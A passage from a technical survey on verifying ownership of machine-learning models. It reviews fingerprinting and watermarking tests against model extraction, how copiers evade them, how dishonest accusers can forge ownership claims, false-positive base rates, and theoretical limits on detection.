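Here y is the suspect's output, w is a set of learned weights, ⟨w, y⟩ multiplies the two element by element and adds up the results, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes v towards 1 for copies and 0 for independent models, and the final score is the average over 100 such pairs. Since training large pools of models takes a lot of computation, LiteGuard adds checkpoints to them, which are the partly trained versions that developers save during training. In the main experiments, each pool contained only one fully trained model and its checkpoints, and the pool of copies included no surrogates.

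The table compares the AUC of both methods on fine-tuned copies and on distilled models.

| Method and task | Fine-tuned copies | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| AnaFP, photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.979 | 0.756 |
| LiteGuard, photographs (CIFAR-100) | 0.996 | 0.786 |
| LiteGuard, predicting a protein property | 1.000 | 0.534 |
| LiteGuard, predicting molecular properties | 0.834 | 0.645 |
| LiteGuard, generating housing records | 0.992 | 0.991 |
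| LiteGuard, generating weather sequences | 0.964 | 0.991 |

For the protein model, LiteGuard recognised every fine-tuned copy but did little better than chance on distilled ones. It showed no such drop on the two generative tasks. The amount of detail in the models' outputs may explain the difference. A student of a generative model has to reproduce whole records or sequences and may pick up the teacher's peculiarities along with them, while a single predicted property carries much less information. This explanation is based on five tasks that differ in many other ways, and the molecular results don't settle it. For distilled image classifiers, no method in the LiteGuard comparison had an AUC above 0.82.

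### Traces of the training data

The owner also knows exactly which examples the victim was trained on. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) argues that every stolen model contains knowledge from that training set, however the model was stolen. If so, the owner can look for this knowledge directly, without a pool of surrogates made by particular attacks. Of the methods in this section, dataset inference comes closest to being designed as a generic defence.

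The test depends on the margin, the distance between an input and the model's decision boundary. Training tends to push the boundary away from the training examples. Maini and colleagues show this in a simple linear classifier with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Part of each input reveals the class, and the rest is D numbers of pure noise with variance σ². After one pass through the data, the classifier's weights for the noise are

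w = Σ yᵢ · noiseᵢ

summed over the m training examples. When the classifier meets one of those examples again, the sum contains that example's own noise. Multiplying the noise by itself gives a positive number, Dσ² on average, which adds to the margin. A new example gets no such bonus, so

average margin on training examples − average margin on new examples = Dσ²

The noise from all the other examples hides the bonus for any single example, but averaging over the whole training set makes it obvious. With D = 900, the calculated chance of a wrong verdict is about 10⁻²⁶.

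This theorem concerns a model trained on the owner's data. A surrogate is usually not trained on that data and learns only from a victim that was. Like the victim's boundary, the surrogate's may well lie far from the private examples, but that has to be shown by experiment.

With a real network, the owner proceeds as follows:

1. For each image, estimate the distance to the boundary. If the suspect returns only labels, the owner adds noise in a random direction and counts the steps until the label changes. Thirty such walks give 30 distances. If the owner has the weights, gradient descent can find the shortest route to each of ten classes under three measures of distance, which also gives 30 numbers.
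2. Train a small scoring network on the victim's own distances, so that it learns to tell private training images from public ones.
3. Score equal numbers of private and public images on the suspect, and compare the two averages with a t-test. A small p-value counts as evidence of copying, and anything else is inconclusive.

In a test with ten private images and access only to labels, a fine-tuned copy of the CIFAR-10 victim had a p-value of about 10⁻²⁷. Surrogates trained on the victim's answers to 500,000 similar photographs had p-values of about 10⁻⁴. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ten images were too few to identify such surrogates, whose p-values were around 0.1. For most of the attacks, Maini and colleagues needed fewer than 50 private images to identify the surrogate with more than 99% confidence. The p-value for the independent model they used as a comparison stayed well above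 any reasonable threshold.

The test works on models already in use, and testing 100 images takes fewer than 30,000 queries. But each query shows the suspect's operator a noisy version of a private image, which could be a serious problem for a hospital or an insurer. The training data also have to be private. If the victim learned from a public collection, a competitor's model trained on the same collection would look stolen.

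### When a rival has similar data

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, found that the comparison with an independent model had been too easy, because that model was trained on the same public images that the scoring network had been given as examples of public data. For a fairer test, they randomly split the CIFAR-10 training images in half and trained the victim on one half and an independent model on the other.

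With ten private images, the test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸ for the victim and about 10⁻⁸ for the independent model. Anyone relying on it would have accused an innocent developer with great confidence, and using more private images made the false evidence stronger. On CIFAR-100 the independent model's p-value was about 0.01. Neither more data nor more layers for the scoring network removed the false positives on CIFAR-10.

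An owner can't solve this by requiring a smaller p-value. In the original experiments, which also used ten images and labels only, genuine CIFAR-10 surrogates had p-values of about 10⁻⁴. Any threshold strict enough to clear this independent model would also have cleared those surrogates, although the comparison is rough because the two studies trained their victim models on different amounts of data.

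The innocent model had trained on neither the private images nor the public ones, so it can't have memorised either group. Szyller and colleagues attribute the result to the similarity of models trained on data from the same distribution. They prove that two networks with the same structure will, with probability at least one half, have expected margins within some ε of each other. That ε can be large for big networks, so the experiment is better evidence than the theorem. Another possible cause is that the CIFAR-10 training and test images differ slightly. Any model trained on images like the owner's might then have slightly higher confidence on the owner's images. An owner could avoid this error by setting aside a random part of the private data before training and using it in place of the public images, since an independent model's outputs shouldn't differ systematically between the two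 parts.

The linear example has its own difficulty, because the owner wants to reveal only a few private examples. For a verdict based on k of them, with the threshold halfway between the two expected results, Szyller and colleagues calculate a false positive rate of

1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example with D = 900 and m = 50,000, revealing 50 examples gives a false positive rate of about 37%. The near-certainty of the original theorem needs the whole training set. A t-test sets its threshold differently, so this isn't the error rate of the practical method, but it shows how little the theorem supports a test on 50 images.

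Companies often have similar data. Szyller and colleagues mention companies that buy data from the same vendor or model the same narrow subject. These companies are also the most likely to compete with each other, and so to accuse each other of copying.

A copier can avoid detection too. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from all inputs, so the private images no longer stand out. Szyller and colleagues tested this where evasion should be hardest, with a thief who had stolen the dataset itself and used the victim's architecture. The p-values rose to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, and taking longer walks to the boundary didn't help. Adversarial training also lowered the copy's accuracy, from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100. The loss on CIFAR-100 would probably make the copy unattractive, but the loss on CIFAR-10 might not, and newer forms of adversarial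 training lose less. The researchers expect adversarial training to work for surrogates as well, but they didn't test it on any.

### Comparing embeddings

Some services sell their models' embeddings. A copier who trains on these vectors gets hundreds of numbers per query, so the surrogate should inherit more from the original model. Both tests described here were designed for graph neural networks, which produce an embedding for each node of a graph, such as a paper in a citation database.

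*GrOVe* gives the suspect and victim models the same graph and compares their embeddings node by node. The distances between embeddings overlapped for surrogates and independent models, so the judge trains a small classifier on examples of both. The classifier takes the squared difference between each pair of corresponding numbers in the two embeddings and labels each node similar or not. The judge rules that the suspect is a surrogate if more than half the nodes are labelled similar. In tests, the classifier labelled about 90% of nodes similar for surrogates and about 10% for independent models.

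Over six datasets, the test missed no surrogates and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of independent models. These independent models were trained on the victim's data, and some also shared its architecture, so the result is much more reassuring than dataset inference's. Extracting a second surrogate from the first, which defeated DAWN, didn't help the copier here. Pruning initially helped once the copier had deleted 20% to 30% of the weights. As with conferrable examples, the test improved once the owner knew what to expect. After the researchers added pruned surrogates to the classifier's training examples, it held up until the copier had deleted 40% of the weights, and deleting more than that lowered the surrogate's accuracy by over five percentage points.

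The attack in these experiments trains the surrogate to reproduce the victim's embeddings. The test could well miss a low-fidelity surrogate, though the researchers knew of no low-fidelity attack on graph networks. A copier might also disguise the embeddings by rotating all the vectors, which changes every number but preserves the distances between nodes, so the embeddings are just as useful to customers. *GrOVe* deals with this by having the judge inspect the registered model for extra layers, which requires the copier's cooperation or a court order.

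*COPYCOP* tries to see through the disguise from outside. The owner searches for stationary points of the victim, inputs where nudging a node's features in a certain direction leaves its embedding almost unchanged. If the embedding doesn't move, no rotated or stretched version of it will move either. For a small step δ in direction w, the relative change in an embedding h is

q = ‖h(x + δw) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

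and the test computes

β = (average q at the victim's stationary points) / (average q at random points)

β should be close to zero for a surrogate but well above zero for an independent model, because the victim's stationary points should have no particular significance for an independent model.

The proof for surrogates assumes that the copying error is much smaller than the step δ. Apart from a constant, the bound on β is the larger of δ and the copying error divided by δ. With a step of 0.1 and an error of 0.001, that is 0.1. If the error rises to 0.1, it is 1, and the bound is no longer useful. The proof for independent models assumes that they don't share a certain fraction of the victim's stationary points. The researchers offer measurements to support this, but it is close to assuming that the fingerprint is unique.

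In experiments on 14 datasets, *COPYCOP*'s average AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00, depending on the victim's architecture. It was perfect in 73% of the combinations of dataset and architecture, though it fell to 0.64 in a few. Some surrogates had a different architecture from the victim's, and 20 to 40 stationary points were enough. Rotating, scaling or lengthening the vectors did not affect its comparisons between surrogates and independent models. With the older test, *GrOVe*, rotating and scaling changed up to 48% of these comparisons, and lengthening the vectors made the test impossible. Adding a constant to each number, however, changed up to 26% of *COPYCOP*'s comparisons and none of *GrOVe*'s.

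These are the best results for any fingerprint on surrogates trained on answers, and *CREDIT*, which also compares embeddings, did similarly well on images. These methods all need embeddings from the suspect, but a company that copied an embedding service to sell, say, fraud warnings would have no reason to reveal its embeddings. The results also don't apply to a victim that returns only labels, since its surrogates have no embeddings to imitate.

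### Fingerprints for language models

A chatbot usually returns only text, and the same model can answer a question in many different words. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, avoid this problem by asking multiple-choice questions. The owner records the victim's normal answer to a question, picks another answer that the victim is unlikely to give, and searches for text that makes the victim switch to it. The owner then puts the altered questions to the suspect and scores it by the share on which it gives the chosen answers.

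To select good questions, the owner uses the log-odds of the chosen answer, L = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. The margin of a fingerprint is

Γ = min(L with the added text, −L without it)

A margin of 2 means that the victim gives the chosen answer at most 12% of the time without the added text and at least 88% of the time with it. Making the margin as large as possible can be counterproductive, because very strong texts also start to change the answers of independent models.

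The new method's AUC averaged 0.986 across four model families and was perfect for three of them. Three earlier methods averaged between 0.79 and 0.91. One of them, TRAP, searches for text that makes the victim produce a random string, and was designed to identify only that exact model. The new method is meant to recognise the victim's relatives as well.

However, those relatives are modified copies. Wu and colleagues count a model as derived if someone fine-tuned, pruned, compressed or otherwise adapted the victim's weights. Their theory also assumes that a derived model behaves much like the victim near each fingerprint. This is reasonable for a lightly fine-tuned copy, but a student trained on the victim's ordinary answers has never seen the strange added texts or learned how the victim reacts to them. It resembles a classifier's surrogate that never saw the triggers of a backdoor watermark.

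The near-perfect AUC for modified copies therefore doesn't show that the test can recognise a distilled model. An owner could learn a lot from the test if it suspects a rival of releasing a lightly altered version of its open-weight model. But if it suspects the rival of training on its chatbot's answers, a negative result would be little reason to drop the suspicion.

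## How often would an independent developer be accused?

An owner whose test misses many surrogates can catch more by accepting a weaker resemblance as proof of copying, but the test will then wrongly flag more independent models. Suppose the scores of independent models follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of surrogates follow curves of the same width whose mean depends on the attack. The table shows the share of independent models that would be wrongly flagged if the test detected 90% of surrogates.

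| Mean score of surrogates | Threshold needed | Independent models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (close copies) | 2.72 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 24% |
| 1 (loose copies) | −0.28 | 61% |

If one test has to cover all three attacks, it needs the lowest threshold and will flag most independent models.

Every test's false positive rate depends on the situation. An innocent developer's model can be wrongly flagged because it happens to resemble the victim model, because some of the victim model's text got into its training data, or because the accuser rigged the evidence.

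### Honest resemblance

Developers working on the same task often use similar data, standard architectures and the same public pre-trained networks. Dataset inference had already flagged independent models trained from scratch on similar data. *Holmes* (2025), which proposes a method for verifying ownership of fine-tuned image models, covers the more common case in which developers start from public networks. In its tests with networks pre-trained on ImageNet, dataset inference misjudged every case, probably because models fine-tuned on similar pictures learn similar features.

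Some tests leave almost no room for a threshold between independent and reused models. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured the distance between models under SAC, a fingerprint that compares their outputs. For dog-breed classifiers, the distance from the victim was 0.080 for independent models and 0.079 on average for models that reused the victim.

A secret watermark key is supposed to prevent this kind of error, but it doesn't always. WaterMax, a text watermark, has the model write several versions of a passage and keeps the one with the most green tokens (the words the key favours). *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) reports a test of whether a suspect model predicted green tokens as it read about 100,000 tokens of rephrased Dickens. With ordinary green lists, the p-values were an unremarkable 0.93 and 0.76. With WaterMax, the p-value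 was one in a million, although the model had never trained on the text. WaterMax selects passages in which the natural next word is green, so any model that predicts ordinary English will appear to have trained on the watermarked text.

The choice of key can cause a similar problem. A key that happens to favour common phrases might raise the green share of unmarked text from 50% to 50.5%. Over 10,000 tokens that adds 1 to the z-score, but over a million it adds 10, which looks like overwhelming proof. Counting each phrase only once should reduce the bias. The researchers also tried 50 keys on 100 unmarked texts and kept the one that performed best. But those texts had 800 characters each, or perhaps 20,000 tokens in all. Chance would move the green share of such a sample by about 0.35 percentage points, so the check could miss a bias that matters in a much longer test.

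### Innocent contact with the victim's text

A developer can collect a victim's published answers from the web or unknowingly receive its answers from contractors. Sander and colleagues mention crowd workers who use ChatGPT for the writing they are paid to do. A model trained on such text isn't strictly independent, but its developer hasn't extracted anything.

An accusation of extraction would then be wrong, even though the positive watermark test would be correct. Sander and colleagues acknowledge that their method "may not be used to detect the use of the other model itself".

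Their measurements suggest that this could happen in practice. If a company hired 100 people to write its training examples and ten of them secretly used the victim's chatbot, the share of marked examples would be high enough to detect using queries alone. With access to the weights, five such writers would be enough.

An independent developer could also be accused after training on a watermarked public dataset. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) tested a model fine-tuned on a watermarked version of Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, and obtained a p-value of 2.2 × 10⁻⁹⁴. After further training on 2.94 million unmarked examples, the p-value was still 2.6 × 10⁻³⁶, so a developer could fail such a test long after using the marked dataset.

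A developer who trains on an ordinary web crawl is probably at less risk of accusation for now. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) reports that the strength of the trace depends partly on the share of training tokens that are watermarked. A few watermarked pages would be a tiny share of a crawl, though that share will presumably grow now that Claude and Gemini both watermark their text. No published study appears to measure how often models trained on recent web text test positive for either watermark.

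Making a test more sensitive increases this risk. The gradient test by Chang and colleagues fails on lightly marked data, so it does not flag developers whose data is slightly contaminated, but it also misses copiers who dilute the victim's answers. A test sensitive enough to flag a copier with 5% marked data would also flag a developer whose data is 5% contaminated. The gradient test responds to the mark and not just to the teacher's style, since it flagged none of 50 students trained on unmarked text from the same teacher.

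Contact with other chatbots' output may also explain why some chatbots give another company's name when asked who made them. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) considers whether this confusion comes from copying or from hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. A model trained on many online chatbot conversations could easily give the wrong name, so a wrong name is weak evidence of extraction.

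### How an accuser can rig the evidence

The owner of a victim model may be dishonest, or may not own a victim at all. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, surveyed 16 watermarks and fingerprints and described a common procedure for them. The accuser registers a model, a set of secret inputs and the labels that a copy should give. A cryptographic commitment, the sealed record used in earlier watermarking schemes, fixes all of this, and a trusted service or public bulletin board timestamps it. In a dispute, the judge accepts the claim if:

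- the accuser's model gives enough of the secret labels;
- the suspect model does too;
- the evidence matches the commitment;
- the commitment is older than any the suspect's developer has made.

These checks don't establish how the accuser chose the inputs. An honest owner uses inputs that get the secret labels only from the victim and its copies, whereas a dishonest accuser looks for inputs that get them from almost any model for the task. Adversarial examples are suitable because many of them fool models trained separately. The accuser trains several models on the sort of data a competitor would use, alters ordinary images until these models all make the desired mistakes, and registers the altered images. The accuser could then accuse any competitor that later releases a model for the same task.

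The timestamp doesn't prevent this. It proves that the evidence existed before the suspect model and hasn't changed since, so it stops an accuser from studying a suspect model and then inventing a secret that matches it. But this accuser doesn't need to know anything about the suspect model. Registering early even helps the accuser, because an innocent developer who registers a model afterwards will have the later date.

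Liu and colleagues tried the attack on CIFAR-10 with a suspect that shared neither architecture nor training images with the accuser's model. The table gives the percentage of secret labels that matched or, for dataset inference, a normalised measure of the effect. The middle threshold is the average of the results for known independent models and known copies, and the strict one is the lowest result for a known copy.

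| Test | Independent models, honest evidence (highest) | Middle threshold | Strict threshold | Independent model, rigged evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with abstract pictures | 10.0 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| Entangled watermark | 1.8 | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| DAWN | 1.0 | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| Conferrable examples | 28.0 | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 |
| Dataset inference | 90.0 | 81.4 | 72.8 | 100 |

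The rigged evidence passed the middle threshold every time. Among the tests in the table, it missed the strict threshold only for DAWN. It also missed it for a sixth scheme, not in the table, whose strict threshold was 100%. Dataset inference scored an independent model higher than a copy even when the evidence was not rigged.

The strict thresholds are also higher than a generic defence could use. The known copies came from fine-tuning the victim itself on its own answers, so they resembled it unusually closely. A judge who wanted to catch surrogates trained from scratch would have to require fewer matches, which would make false claims easier.

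The attack also worked on Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service whose architecture and training data Liu and colleagues did not know. Rekognition returned the wrong label they had chosen for about 68% of their altered photographs of faces. That rate was above the strict threshold of every scheme they tested on the task, so a judge following the rules would have concluded that Amazon had copied their model.

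Training ten helper models took roughly three hours, and making the rigged inputs for CIFAR-10 then took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. An accuser whose own model was 75% accurate could still claim a model that was 86% accurate and pass the middle threshold. The main restriction is that the accuser needs data similar to the suspect's, so a model trained on rare or private data may be safer.

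### False claims against newer tests

Some fingerprints compare two models' outputs instead of looking for particular wrong labels. Shao and colleagues attacked these with abnormally easy images, which nearly every competent model classifies correctly and very confidently. Under the ModelDiff test, the attack cut the distance between independent dog classifiers from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for models that had reused the victim model. Under another test, Zest, the distance fell from 0.177 to 0.114, still above the 0.095 average for models that had reused the victim.

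As a remedy, they have the owner choose a pattern of +1s and −1s and adjust the test inputs until the victim's responses encode it. A suspect's responses must then reproduce the pattern, so agreeing with the victim on easy images is no longer enough. In their experiments this blocked every false claim, raised no false alarms on independent models and still recognised all the reused ones. The result is promising, but an accuser may find better attacks. False claims using entangled watermarks and DAWN also required the suspect model to give specified answers, and they often succeeded.

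Inspecting the weights doesn't necessarily prevent false accusations. HuRef, a fingerprint for language models, combines a model's weights with chosen input tokens. *SELF* (2025) shows that an accuser who crafts those tokens can raise the measured similarity of two unrelated models, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama2-7B, from 28% to 95%. *SELF* proposes computing the fingerprint from the weights alone, so that the accuser has no inputs to manipulate. *SWAP* (2025) describes a similar risk for soft prompts, which are small sets of learned numbers that adapt a large model to a task. A dishonest developer can register in advance a watermark that also appears in other people's prompts.

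### Three remedies and their costs

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge could make the secret inputs so that the accuser can't choose them. For watermarks, the judge would have to take part before the owner releases each model, even though few models will ever be in dispute. Asokan, a co-author, calls this a bottleneck. Many fingerprints don't require the owner to plant anything, so the judge can wait for a dispute. The remedy doesn't work for DAWN, whose secret inputs come from customers' queries, or for dataset inference, where the accuser can manipulate the training data in advance. DAWN's customers could sign their queries, but an accuser could recruit a customer to send rigged ones.

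The judge could instead check how the accuser made the inputs. Cryptographic proofs can show that someone ran a computation correctly, but not that they chose a watermark's starting pictures honestly. For fingerprints, the proof would also have to cover the training of the accuser's model, which would take an enormous amount of computation. More simply, the judge could train several independent models and reject the claim if the evidence implicates them too. This is the most useful of the suggestions because it protects developers against honest resemblance as well as fraud. However, an accuser who can submit many claims may learn enough about the judge's models to make evidence that doesn't implicate them, so the judge has to limit claims or charge for them. The check is also easier for small models. Training ten small image classifiers takes little compute, but training even one independent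 frontier language model for a dispute is not realistic.

The third remedy is for developers to use adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this cut matches from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and training takes 3 to 30 times as long. The developer could still lose the case, because 32.5% is above the middle threshold of 29.0% for the backdoor watermark. An accuser can also alter the images more strongly. This remedy puts the burden of protecting against fraud on innocent developers, and the same training helps copiers remove several kinds of fingerprint and watermark.

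Later proposals make the commitment stricter. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) recommends that claimants commit to the detector, the threshold and the calibration method before anyone examines a suspect. If two claimants both pass, the auditor reports an inconclusive result. *VOW* (2026), a scheme for checking watermarks in individual texts, allows for cheating by the company running the detector. The company must publish a signed record beforehand that fixes the key and the detector. Such rules stop accusers from trying many keys or thresholds and reporting only the best result. Accusers can still commit to rigged inputs, so the judge also needs one of the other checks.

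### Ten copies among a thousand suspects

Even if the accuser is honest and the test has a low false positive rate, many accusations can be wrong when copies are rare. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 models, of which 10 are copies, with a test that detects 90% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of independent models. On average, the test would flag 9 copies and about 10 independent models, so about half of the accusations would be wrong.

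- Of the 10 copies, the test flags 9.
- Of the 990 independent models, it flags about 10.

Slightly more than half the accusations are therefore false, even though each independent developer had only a 1% chance of being accused. In general, the share of accusations that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of suspects that are copies, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Cutting f to 0.1% would leave about one wrong accusation alongside the nine correct ones.

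Choosing suspects carefully also helps. If an owner tests only ten models, and other evidence suggests that about half of them are copies, the same test will produce an average of 4.5 correct accusations and 0.05 wrong ones. A positive result is much more likely to be correct when the owner already had good reason to suspect the model.

A developer's risk of being falsely accused grows with the number of owners who test the model, just as it grows when tests are combined. If 20 owners each test the same independent model, the chance of at least one false accusation is about 18%, provided their errors are unrelated.

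Yang and colleagues, who developed the LiteGuard fingerprint, recommend treating a match as a reason to investigate further, not as a verdict. They warn that false accusations can cause needless legal costs and damage reputations. In the example of 1,000 models, requiring a match on a second test with the same error rates would leave about eight correct accusations and 0.1 wrong ones, if the two tests' errors were unrelated. But if both tests react to a public base model that the suspect shares with the victim, the second may repeat the first one's mistake. Running more queries of the same kind has the same weakness.

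### How many innocent models have researchers tested?

The 1% in this example is an assumption. To measure a false positive rate, researchers need models they know are independent, and they rarely have many. If a test flags none of n such models, and those models are a random sample of the independent models it will be used on, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for large n.

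| Independent models tested, none flagged | False positive rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Many published pools are near the top of this table. When Yang and colleagues varied the number of reference models for their AnaFP fingerprint from 2 to 10, its accuracy levelled off above six. That shows six are enough to choose good fingerprints, but not that they are enough to measure rare errors. *EverTracer* (2025), a fingerprint for language models, reports detection at a false positive rate of 5%. It uses one reference model to correct for phrases that any model would give a high probability, but one model isn't enough to measure how much independent models differ.

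The choice of models in the pool matters as much as their number. AnaFP's least varied pool contained only independent models with the victim's architecture, and its most varied had three architectures. *IrisFP* (2026) counts models as independent if their developers trained them from scratch with different starting weights, architectures or data. Such a pool leaves out the competitor most at risk of a false accusation, who fine-tunes the same public network as the victim on similar data. *IrisFP* also uses its pool to select the fingerprints that best separate copies from independent models, so an unbiased false positive rate must be measured on other models.

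In larger checks, Xu and colleagues ran 100 trials per method to compare their calculated p-values with actual error rates, and Chang and colleagues used 6,500 cases without the relevant watermark. Chang's cases paired 100 keys with only 65 combinations of model and sampling temperature, so they contain far fewer than 6,500 independent models. Researchers can also test claims made with invalid keys. *LineageMark* (2026), a watermark that identifies successive contributors to a model, accepted one of 200 such claims, while an earlier scheme, ELLMark, accepted 176.

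No pool is large enough to confirm a p-value of 10⁻⁹⁴, so a value that small has to be calculated. The calculation can be sound if the randomness comes from the test itself. When a judge draws random labels after a developer has finished a model, that model can match them only by chance, however similar it is to the victim. Chang and colleagues apply the same principle by ranking the real key among decoys, and they claim no p-value below 0.001, the smallest their 1,000 keys allow.

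The calculation is much weaker if it relies on an assumption about how independent models behave. *DeepTracer* (2025), a watermark for image classifiers, estimates the chance that someone else's 2,000 test inputs would trigger the mark by assuming that each gets the required label with probability 0.1. A claim needs 400 matches, which is about 15 standard deviations above the expected 200. If the true probability were 0.2, the claim would succeed about half the time, and an accuser who chose the inputs deliberately could succeed more often. If there is even a one in a thousand chance that resemblance, contamination or fraud has invalidated the assumptions and produced a match, the risk to an innocent developer is at least one in a thousand, even with a calculated p-value of 10⁻⁹⁴.

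## Can any test work against every extraction attack?

Better test inputs can reduce both missed copies and false accusations, but only down to a limit set by how much surrogates differ from independent models. Where the two groups overlap heavily, no test can reliably separate them. Researchers have not proved that this happens for every victim model, so a generic defence may be possible. Nobody has proved that one exists either, and the only method offered with a certificate against extraction assumes the hardest part of its guarantee without proving it.

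### A limit on every test

Imagine that a judge receives a suspect drawn at random, either from the surrogates that some attack produces or from the independent models for the same task. Let p(m) be the probability of drawing a particular model m from the surrogates, and q(m) the probability of drawing it from the independent models. Any test amounts to a set A of models that it flags, so

detection rate − false positive rate = Σ (over models m in A) [p(m) − q(m)]

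This sum is largest when A contains exactly the models with p(m) > q(m). Its largest value is called the total variation distance, D. It is 0 if the two groups are identical and 1 if no model could belong to both. Every test therefore obeys

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + D

If D is 0.05 and the judge tolerates 1% false positives, no test can detect more than 6% of surrogates. In the earlier example of ten copies among a thousand suspects, a test that reached this limit would flag 0.6 copies on average and about ten independent models.

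An owner can't get past this limit by sending more queries, because it applies even to a judge who knows everything about the suspect. Suppose that independent models produce a watermark's green tokens 50% of the time on average, and that this share varies between models with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Surrogates average 51%, with the same spread. A judge might establish from a few million tokens that a suspect's share is 51.3%, but about one independent model in ten has a share at least that high. At a 1% false positive rate, a test of the green share would catch about 9% of surrogates, however many queries the owner sent.

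A secret key can make D much larger, because the judge then considers the key and the model together. A surrogate that has learned the watermark is related to the key, whereas an independent model is not, because the owner drew the key at random. D can then be close to 1, so the limit doesn't rule out provenance tests in general. How well they can work depends on what each attack leaves in the surrogate.

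Detecting several attacks with one test can also be harder than detecting each one alone. Suppose independent models come in two equally common types, and one attack always produces the first type while another always produces the second. For either attack alone, D is 0.5, so a test can do better than chance. But if copiers use both attacks equally often, their surrogates have the same distribution as the independent models, so no test can detect both attacks at a higher rate than it flags innocent developers.

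### What happens when every model is right?

On a task with definite answers, surrogates and independent models give more similar answers as they become more accurate. Suppose a judge asks k ordinary questions, and every model gets each one wrong with probability at most e. Any model answers all k correctly with probability at least 1 − ke, and a fully correct set of answers is the same whoever trained the model. If the judge uses only these answers, D is therefore at most ke. For an error rate of one in 2,000 and a test of 100 questions, this bound is 0.05.

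This ceiling rises with the number of questions, and at 2,000 questions it no longer constrains the test. The owner can also ask about things that have no right answer, such as the class of an abstract picture, or look at how a chatbot words a correct proof. The argument is therefore strongest for classifiers that return only a label for ordinary inputs. It matters less for language models, though a copier can still push one towards correct answers with further training on problems that have checkable solutions.

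D also depends on what the judge has access to. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, after further training, a test of the students' answers no longer detected the watermark, but a test that used their weights still did.

Nobody can calculate D for real models, because that would require knowing every model that copiers and honest developers might produce. Yang and colleagues faced this problem when designing AnaFP, because their formula used worst cases over "two theoretically infinite sets". Experiments can show that D is large for a particular attack. If a test detects 90% of surrogates and flags 1% of independent models, D must be at least 0.89. But a failed test doesn't show that D is small, because a better test might succeed.

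An owner also cannot infer D from how closely a student resembles its teacher. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) studies whether an adversary can tell a student's replies from the teacher's. A student might be easy to tell apart from both its teacher and independent models.

### Can a copier always wash out a watermark?

A well-known impossibility theorem concerns watermarks in individual texts and images. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that no such watermark can withstand every efficient attacker if two assumptions hold:

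- The attacker can judge whether a changed answer is still as good a response to the prompt as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

The attacker changes a few words, keeps the change if the answer is no worse, and repeats. The new text doesn't have to mean the same as the original; an essay, for example, only has to earn the same grade. After enough steps, the text no longer depends on its starting point or on the owner's key, so the detector flags it only at the false positive rate. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the scheme, and can use models much weaker than the victim.

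In experiments on text from Llama2-7B, the attack cut the average z-score of a green-list watermark from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4's ratings slightly favored the original texts, by 0.09 on a scale where 1 would mean a strong preference for the original every time.

A copier could treat the victim's answers this way before training on them. But a mark too faint to detect in one text may be obvious across many. If unmarked texts have an average z of 0 and their scores are independent, 100 texts with an average of 1.6 have a combined z of 16. The copier would therefore have to continue the process on every answer in the transfer set until almost none of the mark was left.

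The argument might also apply to the surrogate itself. The "answer" would be the surrogate's weights, its quality would be the surrogate's accuracy, and each small change would be a little more training. A copier who could move randomly from the surrogate to any other equally accurate model would eventually reach one with no trace of the victim.

Zhang and colleagues don't claim this, and they treat signatures in a network's weights as a separate subject. For models, the second assumption is the doubtful one. Replacing a few words is quick, but moving through small changes from one neural network to an unrelated one of the same quality might take as long as training from scratch. The "basins" that Chang and colleagues found suggest that ordinary further training doesn't change a network enough.

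Venturi and Ateniese (2025) proved in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* that no watermark in a string of bits survives if an attacker may change more than half of the bits. For an alphabet of q symbols, the limit is 1 − 1/q of the symbols, or three-quarters if there are four, because replacing every symbol at random changes about that many and destroys all connection with the original. They also constructed schemes that come close to the limit. But a copier doesn't make a surrogate by editing something the owner marked, so there is no number of edits to compare with this limit.

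Cryptographers who watermark ordinary programs face a problem closer to extraction. No watermark can protect a function that someone can learn from its outputs, because the learner can write a new program for it. Cryptographers therefore work mostly with functions designed to be impossible to learn. An extractable victim model is learnable almost by definition, though this impossibility result doesn't account for how much effort learning takes.

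### How much can an answer carry?

If a prompt asks for the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format, there is only one good answer, and the owner can't hide a mark in it. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, calculated how much such a lack of choice hinders detection. If a watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and the false positive rate is α, even the best detector misses at least this share of marked texts:

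Σ (over possible texts x) max(P(x) − α, 0)

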